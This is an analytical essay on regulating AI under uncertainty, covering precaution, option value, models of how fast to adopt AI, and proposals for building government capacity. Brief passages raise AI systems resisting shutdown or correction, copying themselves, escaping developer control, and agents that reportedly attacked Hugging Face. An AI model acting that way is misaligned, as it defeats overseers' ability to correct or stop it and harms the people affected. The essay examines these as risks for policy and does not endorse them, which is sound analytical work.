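Suppose the credible chance of catastrophe ranges from 0.25% to 12%, as it did for the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Having no rule is best at the bottom of the range and the strict rule is best at the top, so both options pass the first step. At 12%, the expected loss is 122 without the rule and 110 with it, so the chooser adopts the rule. If the range stopped at 5%, the strict rule would never be the best option, and the chooser would eliminate it in the first step.

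With only these two options, the method amounts to an ordinary cost-benefit test that uses the highest credible probability. This makes precaution usable without a precise forecast and seems to be what Tokson wants. The remaining dispute is over which estimates are credible. A quarter of the experts in the tournament gave figures above 12%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say that none of the figures should be used in the calculation.

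### Ruin, and one release at a time

Taleb, Read and three co-authors gave a different reason for caution in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. They reserve the precautionary principle for "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. Ordinary losses average out over time, and a company or country can learn from them, but no later gains can make up for ruin.

The mathematics concerns repeated exposure. If each release of a new AI model carries an independent chance $q$ of ruin, the probability of surviving $n$ releases is

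$$(1-q)^n,$$

which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. At $q=0.1\%$, it falls below one half after about 700 releases. A gamble that looks acceptable once can be fatal as a habit. Read adds that uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, because an unreliable model of a danger leaves room for outcomes worse than the model predicts.

Two of the argument's assumptions may not hold for AI. First, the risk may fall with each release. If the first release carries a 0.1% risk and engineers learn enough to halve it each time, the total never reaches 0.2%. Second, Read has in mind cases with a small upside and an open-ended downside, but AI's upside may be very large and might even include protection against ruin from other causes. Suppose that engineered pandemics and nuclear war together carry a 0.1% chance of ruin each year. Humanity then has a 90.5% chance of surviving the next century. If AI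 halved that danger but carried a one-off 3% chance of ruin, the chance of survival would rise to 92.3%. These numbers are invented, but in such a case even a person who cares only about avoiding ruin could want AI developed.

Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, identifies a problem with applying the principle to a series of decisions. Each AI release may add too little danger to call for precaution, even though the releases together add a great deal. Suppose a regulator steps in only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%. Fifty releases at 0.1% each would all pass, yet together they carry a risk of about 4.9%. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess releases individually or together, and Vredenburgh fears that politicians will take the shorter view, as they have with climate change.

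The difficulty comes from applying a fixed threshold to each release. If a regulator instead weighs expected harm against expected benefit, fifty similar releases bring roughly fifty times as much of both, so the conclusion hardly changes. A regulator who wants a threshold could limit the total risk from all releases in a year and count each new model against that limit. This would prevent individually acceptable risks from adding up to an unacceptable one, but officials would have to estimate tiny probabilities that they cannot measure.

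### The costs of caution

Critics of precaution emphasize the benefits that rules prevent. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that if a government bases its policy on worst cases, the best cases will never happen. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, for AI, this approach means the state enforces existing laws, encourages voluntary standards, and otherwise lets developers proceed. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at that time. The chapter appeared four months before ChatGPT, so its conclusion about timing needs a new defence.

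Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that no rule can prevent a harm that nobody can foresee, so society will suffer some harm while it learns how to use AI. She favours rules for particular uses over general ones. Her argument is persuasive for errors that people survive and can correct, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. It doesn't rebut Taleb and his co-authors, who are concerned with errors that nobody would survive to learn from.

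Some defenders of precaution reply that consent makes the difference. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar report a comparison with Russian roulette, which a person may perhaps play alone but may never play by pointing the gun at somebody else, however small the danger. AI developers do expose billions of people to a risk they have not agreed to. But taken literally, the comparison would also forbid driving, since every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians. Patients who die waiting for a treatment have not agreed to the delay either.

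Forgone cures can be set against the danger in a rough calculation. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying it by one year costs 6 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{6\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.075\%,$$

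or three-quarters of one tenth of a percentage point. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold is 0.375 points. These are small numbers, and they would be smaller still if future generations counted. A year's delay can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who expects enormous benefits from AI. But the year has to reduce the danger. If developers learn nothing from it about making AI safe, the lives lost buy nothing.

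Rivals, whom both President Trump and Anthropic have cited as a reason not to hold back, make it doubtful that a delay would reduce it. Suppose that a careful country has an 80% chance of building AGI first and would run a 4% risk of catastrophe, while its rival would run an 8% risk. The overall risk is 4.8%. A safety law halves the careful country's risk to 2% but slows it down, so that the rival becomes more likely to win. If $y$ is the rival's new chance of building AGI first, the overall risk is

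$$8y + 2(1-y) = 2 + 6y \ \text{per cent}.$$

The law makes the world safer as long as $y$ stays below about 47%, which is more than double the rival's chances without the law. If the rival were as careful as the country was before the law, the law would reduce the risk unless the rival became certain to win. On these assumptions, competition is a strong objection to a long halt by one country but a weak one to rules that delay developers by a few weeks. The calculation leaves out what the winner might do with its power, which for many people is the main reason to fear losing.

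Caution can concentrate power at home as well. Large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones, and a lasting worldwide halt would need inspectors with wide powers over computers everywhere. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some technologies might be so destructive that only pervasive surveillance and strong global government could prevent disaster, though he recognised that such powers could entrench tyranny. However, an unregulated race could leave one company or state in control of systems that nobody else can match. The risk of concentrated power is more a reason to reject badly designed rules, and to split licensing and inspection powers between several bodies, than a reason to have no rules.

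### What nuclear power does and doesn't teach

Critics of AI regulation often cite nuclear power, where fear of a rare disaster led countries to burn more coal. One example of precaution going wrong is the philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 argument, recounted by Sunstein, for using maximin in decisions about nuclear energy, provided that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Elster also dismissed sun, wind and water as merely interesting side options, and Sunstein asks what unstated judgement of probability lay behind that remark. Elster relied on probabilities when he decided which alternatives to compare, even though his rule didn't use them.

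Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They found that the total cost far exceeded even high estimates of what Germany gained from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

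Japan shut its own reactors, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated, also in 2019, that more expensive heating led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They concluded that the shutdown had caused more deaths than the accident. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. All these figures depend on assumptions about what would have generated the power instead, but it is hard to dispute that using less nuclear power leads to more deaths.

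The cases show that a precaution can kill more people than the danger it guards against, and that the victims may go unnoticed because nobody can identify them individually. The cases are evidence against shutting down a technology without asking what will replace it, but they are much weaker evidence against testing and reporting rules, because nuclear plants operate under far stricter rules than AI companies do, and the deaths came from closing the plants.

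The analogy with nuclear power also fails in ways that matter for a ban. A reactor accident can devastate a region but not end humanity, which is why Taleb and his co-authors did not apply their principle to nuclear power on a local scale. Engineers also had decades of operating records by 2011, whereas nobody has a record of systems more capable than people. The harm from giving up nuclear power was better known too, because doctors can measure what coal smoke does to lungs. The cures that a halt in AI would delay are forecasts, about as uncertain as the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent.

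Competition makes AI a harder case for caution than nuclear power in one respect. Closing a German reactor did not make a Chinese one more likely to melt down, but halting AI research in one country might lead another to take more risks. Some mistakes of caution also last longer than others. Japan has restarted some of its reactors, but Germany closed its last three in 2023 and has been dismantling the plants.

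## When does the chance to learn more favour waiting, and when does it favour acting now?

Irreversible steps matter most when people expect to know more later, because they cannot undo such a step if they learn it was a mistake. Germany cannot restart a reactor it has dismantled, and a developer cannot recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between developing wilderness and preserving it. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but if it builds now and later finds that people valued the valley more than it thought, it can't put the valley back. The project's benefits therefore have to exceed its cost by enough to make up for losing the chance to decide later with better information. The French economist Claude Henry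 independently reached much the same result that year.

Economists call the value of a chance to learn more "option value", or sometimes "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome has a reason to wait.

### What a delay is worth

An invented example shows how large that reason is. Suppose that deploying a technology yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and that there is a 5% chance that it is not. Going ahead now is worth

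$$0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 45.$$

Holding back for a while costs $c$. What society gets for that cost depends on what it learns in the meantime.

| What happens during the delay | Value of holding back | Delay pays if $c$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is certain to emerge | $95-c$ | 50 |
| Nobody learns anything | $45-c$ | It never pays |
| There is a 20% chance of learning the truth in time | $55-c$ | 10 |
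| The same, with a 10% chance that the restriction becomes permanent and yields 0 | $49.5-c$ | 4.5 |

A 5% chance of losing 1,000 to a dangerous deployment is an expected loss of 50. Learning helps only by preventing that deployment, so if $\ell$ is the chance of learning in time, the expected gain from delay is $50\ell$. If nothing is learned, delay brings only losses, however great the danger.

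The calculation changes for someone who thinks danger is more likely. Above a risk of about 9.1%, going ahead has a negative expected value, so that person would hold back anyway. Only good news would then be valuable, because it would allow a safe technology to go ahead. At a risk of 20%, a 20% chance of learning the truth is worth 16.

The last row of the table shows that the delay isn't worthwhile if the restriction has more than about an 18% chance of becoming permanent, even if the delay itself does no harm.

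The option value of waiting also shrinks when society can undo the deployment. Suppose officials can withdraw a dangerous technology before it does more than 100 of damage. Going ahead is then worth 90, and a 20% chance of first learning whether the technology is dangerous raises that only to 91. The most it is worth giving up for the delay therefore falls from 10 to 1.

### The technology and the rule can both be hard to reverse

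In the 1990s the economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that climate policy involves two irreversibilities. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions early. But a power company that builds a costly low-carbon plant can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting before ordering it to build one. The OECD makes the same point about policy in general, using fishing fleets as an example of an investment that owners can't convert to other uses.

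"Wait and see" can mean delaying the technology until its dangers are clearer, or delaying regulation until the need for it is clearer. Supporters of either policy can appeal to option value, so that appeal alone doesn't settle which is better. The answer depends on whether deploying the technology or regulating it would be harder to undo, and on how bad it would be to be stuck with either.

AI offers examples on both sides.

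| Step | Why it is hard to undo | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone can copy them, and the developer can't delete the copies | Old models matter less once defenders have better ones |
| Coming to depend on AI | Firms, schools and public offices lose the staff and skills they would need to go back | They can keep some people in practice |
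| Losing control of a capable system | It might copy itself or resist shutdown | Operators may be able to stop a weaker system |
| Developing only one kind of AI | Skills, chips and software build up around it | Public money can keep rival designs alive |
| Passing a strict law | Repeal needs another majority, and those who gain from the law defend it | The legislature can include an expiry date |

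Dependence may be the least dramatic of these and the most likely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Laws can last too. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force fifty years later, although aircraft design had advanced.

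Early regulation can entrench bad laws, but a legislature can repeal them with effort, so they are less permanent than the worst outcomes on the list, such as extinction. In the invented example, the 10% chance of a permanent restriction carries an expected loss of 5.5, compared with 50 for the 5% chance of a dangerous deployment. Someone who thinks AI's benefits would be far larger than 100, or the danger far smaller, could reverse that ranking.

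### When the prospect of learning favours doing less now

Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when a decision-maker can choose how much to develop. AI policy nearly always involves this kind of choice, since governments decide how widely and how fast companies may deploy a system.

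Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information later can call for either more or less caution today. The direction depends on how the benefit of one more unit of caution today varies with what people come to believe later. The prospect of learning calls for more caution now if a graph of that benefit against those beliefs curves upwards, and less if it curves downwards.

A second invented example shows how the chance to learn could favour waiting. Suppose an AI system has one of two flaws, equally likely, and either would eventually cause damage costing 100. A broad safeguard against both costs 30 and must be installed today. A fix for one flaw costs 20 and can wait until next year. If nobody will learn which flaw it is, a government that waits has to buy both fixes for 40, so it should buy the broad safeguard now. If researchers are certain to identify the flaw by next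 year, the government should wait and pay 20. Waiting costs less on average whenever the chance of identifying the flaw exceeds one half.

Waiting is safe in this example because nothing terrible happens in the meantime. Many arguments for letting AI develop until specific problems appear depend on a similar assumption, that engineers will find an inexpensive, targeted remedy before the damage occurs. Engineers often do find one for a chatbot's bad behaviour, but the assumption is much less secure for a system that might resist correction.

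Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a related case in 2000, a product whose harm builds up with use. Better information later has two effects on how much of it people should use today. It lets them adapt, which makes today's exposure less worrying. But it also makes the future more variable, because people will cut back sharply after bad news, and a prudent person keeps a larger reserve against a variable future. For a common family of preferences, the prospect of learning justifies cutting back now only if prudence is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. If $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, the condition becomes

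$$\gamma + 1 > 2\gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma < 1.$$

Economists often use values above 1 for relative risk aversion. With those values, and if nothing is irreversible, the prospect of better science is a reason for somewhat less restraint today. Irreversibility is a reason for more caution, so the net effect depends on which of the two is larger. A government therefore can't justify a restriction merely by saying that scientists will soon know more.

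### Why a faster-growing technology might need slower adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built one of the first economic models of how fast society should adopt a technology like AI. In the model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have already switched can't switch back.

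Society learns simply by waiting. If $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which a coming disaster would show itself, then as long as nothing happens the belief falls according to

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

Acemoglu and Lensman start $\mu$ at 20% and set $\lambda$ at 5% a year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Industries with little potential for harm should adopt first, and more dangerous ones should follow as confidence grows.

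In their illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year in both cases. This counterintuitive result comes from their assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement also makes the harm grow faster.

The discount rate makes the effect stronger. Future gains and losses count for 4% less with each year of delay, while the harm from an irreversible mistake grows with the technology. A permanent harm that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of $1/(0.04-0.026)$, or about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. The gains from a fast-growing technology also come mostly in the distant future, so adopting it a few years later loses only a small share of them.

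The model's best-known result, that faster growth calls for slower adoption, reverses if the harm in an industry is less than what the new technology produces there. Faster growth should then bring faster adoption. People who expect AI to cause ordinary, manageable harm can therefore accept the model and reject that best-known result. But if nobody knows whether the harm will be large or small, any chance of large harm lengthens the best delay.

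In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy, so an industry that should adopt last might adopt first. A single tax on AI can slow adoption in every industry but can't change the order. They show that a government can do better than no regulation by keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until a later date, while leaving the others free to choose.

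The 40- and 60-year figures are much less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters, and they say the relevant values are hugely uncertain. The model also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, so it excludes the case where AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. The people who expect that growth are often the most worried about AI.

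### What if people learn only by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the dangers at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that information in their model arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the best rate of adoption depends on how people learn about harms. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it, so nobody learns anything without adoption. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without any real-world use.

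| Effect of the chance to learn on early adoption | If adoption can be reversed | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn through use** | Speeds it up | Slows it for those who expect AI to be worthwhile; can speed it up for those who don't |
| **People learn in the laboratory** | No effect | Slows it for those who expect AI to be worthwhile; no effect for those who don't |

The invented example fits this set-up if the technology yields 100 in each of two periods when safe and −1,000 in each when not. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the risk is below 9.1%. If people learn through use and can withdraw a harmful technology after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile up to a risk of about 16.7%, assuming negligible discounting. Between these two levels of risk, adoption brings an expected loss in the first period but is still worthwhile, because a technology that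 proves safe would bring a further gain in the second.

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn through use should lead people who think the risk is low to adopt less at first, and people who think it is somewhat higher to adopt more. At a risk of 5%, a planner who can't learn would adopt the technology everywhere, while one who can learn should start with 95% of uses. At 10%, a planner who can't learn would never adopt it, but one who can should start with about 45% of uses and move to full adoption if nothing goes wrong. A planner who can learn should choose a complete ban only if the risk is above about 11%.

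This is a serious challenge to a pause. If AI's effects on schools or elections can be discovered only through use, a government that bans that use will know no more when the ban ends. Gans mentions generative AI in education, where a laboratory study might show that it makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the new ways of learning that teachers develop over several years.

However, his argument depends on damage rising in proportion to use. Suppose a trial covering 5% of users is certain to reveal whether a technology is safe, and a dangerous technology does 5% of its full damage in the trial. The trial is then worth 92.5 before subtracting the loss from delay, against 45 for full deployment at once. But if a dangerous system would do all its damage however few people use it, as a system that escaped its developer's control might, the trial itself could cause the full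 damage, and it is worth only 45 minus the loss from delay.

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compares to the harms people feared from earlier information technology. His argument for faster adoption is a good one when the harms are of that kind, but it does little to support releasing a system that could do irreparable damage the first time it fails.

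He also examines spending that limits the damage when something goes wrong, such as retraining for workers or stronger computer security. Such spending partly replaces learning, so a country that can absorb more harm has less reason to wait. In the first example, halving the damage from 1,000 to 500 also halves the value of a 20% chance of learning, from 10 to 5.

If a design turns out to be harmful, a regulator can do little unless an alternative exists. Gans cites nuclear power, where engineers settled early on designs chosen for military reasons over ones that might have been safer. He recommends public funding for kinds of AI that companies neglect. That funding would also be useful if Yann LeCun is right that language models are a dead end.

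### How much danger is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves learning out and asks how large a gamble on AI would be worthwhile if everyone knew the odds. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society should go on as long as

$$\text{annual risk} \times \text{value of a year of life} \leq \text{annual growth},$$

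where he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the value today is about 6. It follows that nobody should start using the AI if the risk is above $10\%/6$, or about 1.7% a year.

Below that level, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the same $\gamma$ as before. At a risk of 1% a year and $\gamma = 1$, society should run it for 40 years, accepting about a one in three chance of extinction along the way. Survivors would be 55 times richer. With $\gamma = 2$, society should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk. People who are already comfortable gain little from more goods and have more to lose. If $\gamma$ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption would not justify a large gamble.

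Longer lives could justify the gamble on AI. If AI also cured diseases, people would gain years of life, which would not lose their value the way extra goods do. Much of the disagreement about how much danger to accept may therefore be about medicine much more than growth. Jones also observes that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the gamble, which legislators in wealthy countries can easily overlook.

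He describes his risk figures as made up, and the results are extremely sensitive to them. At $\gamma = 1$, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. If a plausible error in one number can change the best policy this much, a better estimate of that number is very valuable, and so is any policy that makes the estimate possible before society commits itself.

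Small technical choices also affect the results. Houlden's post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to the choice of whether to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

Jones has since turned to what society should pay for safety. His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list a paper called "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?" The figures in his earlier model suggest the answer could be large, since they imply that a middle-aged American values their life at around $10 million. At that rate, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $10,000 to each such person, or three months' consumption. The calculation does not show whether any spending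 could cut the risk by that much.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, combine learning through use and learning through waiting in one model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). A company decides each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. It learns some things about the danger by scaling up and others as time passes. For example, a side effect may appear only when many people have used a product and several years have passed.

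Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but captures a larger share of the gains, or bears a smaller share of the harm, than society does. They find that when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how willing it is to take risks, the policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology can scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

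The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose for scaling up the technology itself, given only public information. The company is free to go slower. Because it likes risk more than society does, it will slow down only when its private information is bad enough to outweigh that preference, and society is better off when it does. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's knowledge without having to obtain it.

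They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. Governments often announce rules and then relax them under pressure, and companies plan on this, so a rule that stays in the regulator's interest at every stage is easier to believe.

A slower pace can help even when nobody learns whether a technology was dangerous, because engineers may fix the danger in the meantime. In the first example, suppose a delay gives a 20% chance of repairing the technology if it is dangerous. The risk falls from 5% to 4%, and the value of deployment rises from 45 to 56. Adding a 20% chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous raises the value to 64. The delay is then worthwhile if waiting loses less than 19 in value, almost twice the limit for learning alone.

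The guarantee holds only under limited conditions. The regulator still needs a starting belief about how likely the danger is, and forecasters disagree about that. The model has only one company, so it leaves out races between firms or countries, and it doesn't allow for anyone breaking the speed limit. It also treats the company as more willing than society to take risks, which is plausible for AI firms but would be wrong for a hospital that avoided a useful system for fear of being sued.

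Koh and Sanguanmoo take no position on where the limits should be. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even without that incident, a harmless outcome would be weak evidence that a pause was a mistake. In the first example, delay will look unnecessary afterwards 95% of the time, but it is still the right choice if the learning is worth more than what is lost by waiting.

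### Will the answers come in time?

Every argument for waiting in order to learn assumes that we will learn what we need to know before the irreversible step. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects the most basic disagreements about AI to remain open until it is too late to change course (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision, and wants a pause in development now.

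However, late evidence alone doesn't justify a pause. If nobody will learn anything in time, waiting has no option value, and the decision rests on today's odds. Someone who puts the danger at 5% in the first example should then go ahead, because waiting would only cost money. At Irving's 50%, going ahead is worth −450, so restraint is right whether or not anyone learns more. His estimate of the danger therefore supports the pause far more than his prediction about the evidence does.

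The prediction is more damaging to the case for letting AI develop and regulating it once harm appears. That plan depends on withdrawing a dangerous technology in time. If officials can do that with a loss of only 100, going ahead is worthwhile as long as the risk is below 50%. If they can't, it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 9.1%. For anyone whose estimate of the risk is between those figures, the choice depends on whether the evidence will come in time.

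Whether to wait or act now depends partly on how fast AI develops. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of settling whether a dangerous kind of AI can be made safe. They have about a 14% chance of finding out before it arrives if it is three years away, and about a 64% chance if it is twenty years away. According to Reed's August 2026 summary of an interview, Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but he readily allows that it could take ten to twenty and hopes it will.

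A pause also helps more when the danger is near. With the same numbers, a five-year pause adds 19 percentage points to the chance of learning in time if dangerous AI is three years away, but only 8 points if it is twenty years away, because researchers would probably have found the answer by then without a pause. People who disagree about timelines can therefore reasonably disagree about a pause, even if they agree about everything else.

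All of this assumes that researchers can learn what they need without building the dangerous system. That may not be true. Irving says in the interview that all the evidence that the companies' safety methods work comes from models still below human level in important respects. If methods that control today's models fail only on systems more capable than people, studying today's models for longer will not reveal the failure. A pause would then be worthwhile only if it produced better theory or better methods.

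Irving's claim is too sweeping if it covers every important question about AI. The July attack exposed badly secured tests while people could still act on the problem. Evidence about dependence will come more slowly, possibly after schools and offices can no longer go back to working without AI. His claim is most convincing about controlling systems that exceed human ability, because the first clear evidence there might be a failure that nobody can correct.

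People can also fail to recognise evidence when it arrives. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026) disputes a New York Times editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous invention "once it decides to". The essay draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima that people can build things whose effects they can't imagine. They may know that an invention could kill millions and still fail to feel that it matters. Advocates of AI, meanwhile, can describe cured diseases and abundance in vivid detail.

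For new evidence to help, researchers have to find it, officials have to believe it, and a government has to act on it before the step becomes irreversible. If each of these has a 60% chance, given that the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is about 22%.

In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, which would improve the first of these chances. The first example gives a rough idea of their possible value. Raising the chance of learning in time from 20% to 30% increases the value of the learning by half, which adds 5 to the value of a delay. A government would gain nothing from the measurements if it would deploy the technology whatever the results.

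## How can a government keep its options open without regulating heavily now?

If clear evidence of AI's dangers arrives late, governments will have little time to assemble the experts, information and legal powers they need to respond. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to start assembling them now. They call this strategy "radical optionality". In their essay of that name, published in April 2026, they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for the time being while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They rely on four assumptions:

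1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

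They don't defend the first assumption, which they say is beyond the scope of the essay.

### Against leaving it to the market, and against strict precaution

Winter and Bullock agree with much of the libertarian case. They think the American government was right to leave the early internet alone and wrong to overregulate nuclear power. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments will intervene whatever their principles, and they will do it badly if they are unprepared. Winter and Bullock conclude that people who oppose all AI regulation usually doubt, perhaps without saying so, that AI will become that powerful.

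That conclusion is hasty, because the accelerationists whom Bengio describes expect very powerful AI and oppose restrictions for that reason. Still, accelerationists who think the state will eventually intervene have reason to want it to be competent. Events in 2026 support the prediction of clumsy intervention. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls.

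Winter and Bullock also reject a ban that lasts until developers prove their systems safe. Like other critics of precaution, they point to foreign rivals and to disasters that AI might prevent. Because nobody can yet weigh the benefits against the risks, they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This rule is weak support in a debate about extinction, because people can only look back on technologies that didn't wipe out humanity, however great the risk was.

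They make a better case against rules that depend on foresight. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. Detailed AI rules written today could also become obsolete. They add that a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so readers who still want strict rules can support the modest measures while they campaign for stronger ones.

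### What a government would build

| Measure | What Winter and Bullock propose |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to a government office |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether those policies are adequate and whether companies follow them |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers to a designated agency even if nobody has broken a law |
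| Testing | Governments test frontier models themselves and subsidise independent testers |
| Security | Governments set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft and share intelligence about the threats |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
| Flexible definitions | An agency decides which models the rules cover and updates the definition |

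They also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has federal rules to replace them.

Academics and campaigners can examine what companies publish, while confidential reports to the government can include details that would help competitors or criminals if they became public. California, New York and the European Union already require some disclosure of this kind. The Biden administration proposed reporting duties for the most advanced models but left office before imposing them, and the proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

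American whistleblower protections have a gap. California's frontier AI law protects people who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Other employees are generally protected only when they report a breach of the law, and a company can endanger the public without breaking the law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and Winter and Bullock point out that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal.

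### How much survives if transformative AI is far away?

Three months later, Bullock (2026) argued from a weaker premise. He wrote that the argument is "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI within about 15 years. He didn't try to persuade people who are certain it won't arrive in their lifetimes.

Even a small chance of transformative AI can justify building regulatory capacity. Suppose, as an invented example, that this capacity costs $1 billion a year for ten years and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if transformative AI arrived in that time. The programme is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 1%. If it cost ten times as much and prevented the same damage, the chance would have to be above 10%. Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely this decade can therefore support a modest programme but reasonably reject an expensive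 one.

Some of these measures also stay useful longer than others. A reporting system set up in 2027 could still be useful in 2050, but many of the experts hired to run it would have retired, and the others might know little about the AI systems in use by then. Someone who expects a long wait should prefer a small permanent staff that can grow quickly, though a government can't tell in advance whether the wait will be long.

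If progress levelled off and transformative AI was clearly not on the way, incident reports, whistleblower protection and secure laboratories would still help against harm from today's systems. Only the reserve of staff and powers for a dramatic intervention would be redundant. Winter and Bullock therefore concede too much when they say their policies would be "mostly redundant" in that case.

### Negligible burdens and almost unlimited spending

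Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The Biden-era proposal fits that description, since by their account it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The test results in the email take work to produce, but leading developers already run such tests. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are more burdensome, though they expect the burden to be fairly small if auditors protect trade secrets.

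Whether a cost is negligible depends on the company's size. A duty that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The proposal covers only the largest developers, so the claim that its costs are negligible depends on an agency choosing the cutoff well.

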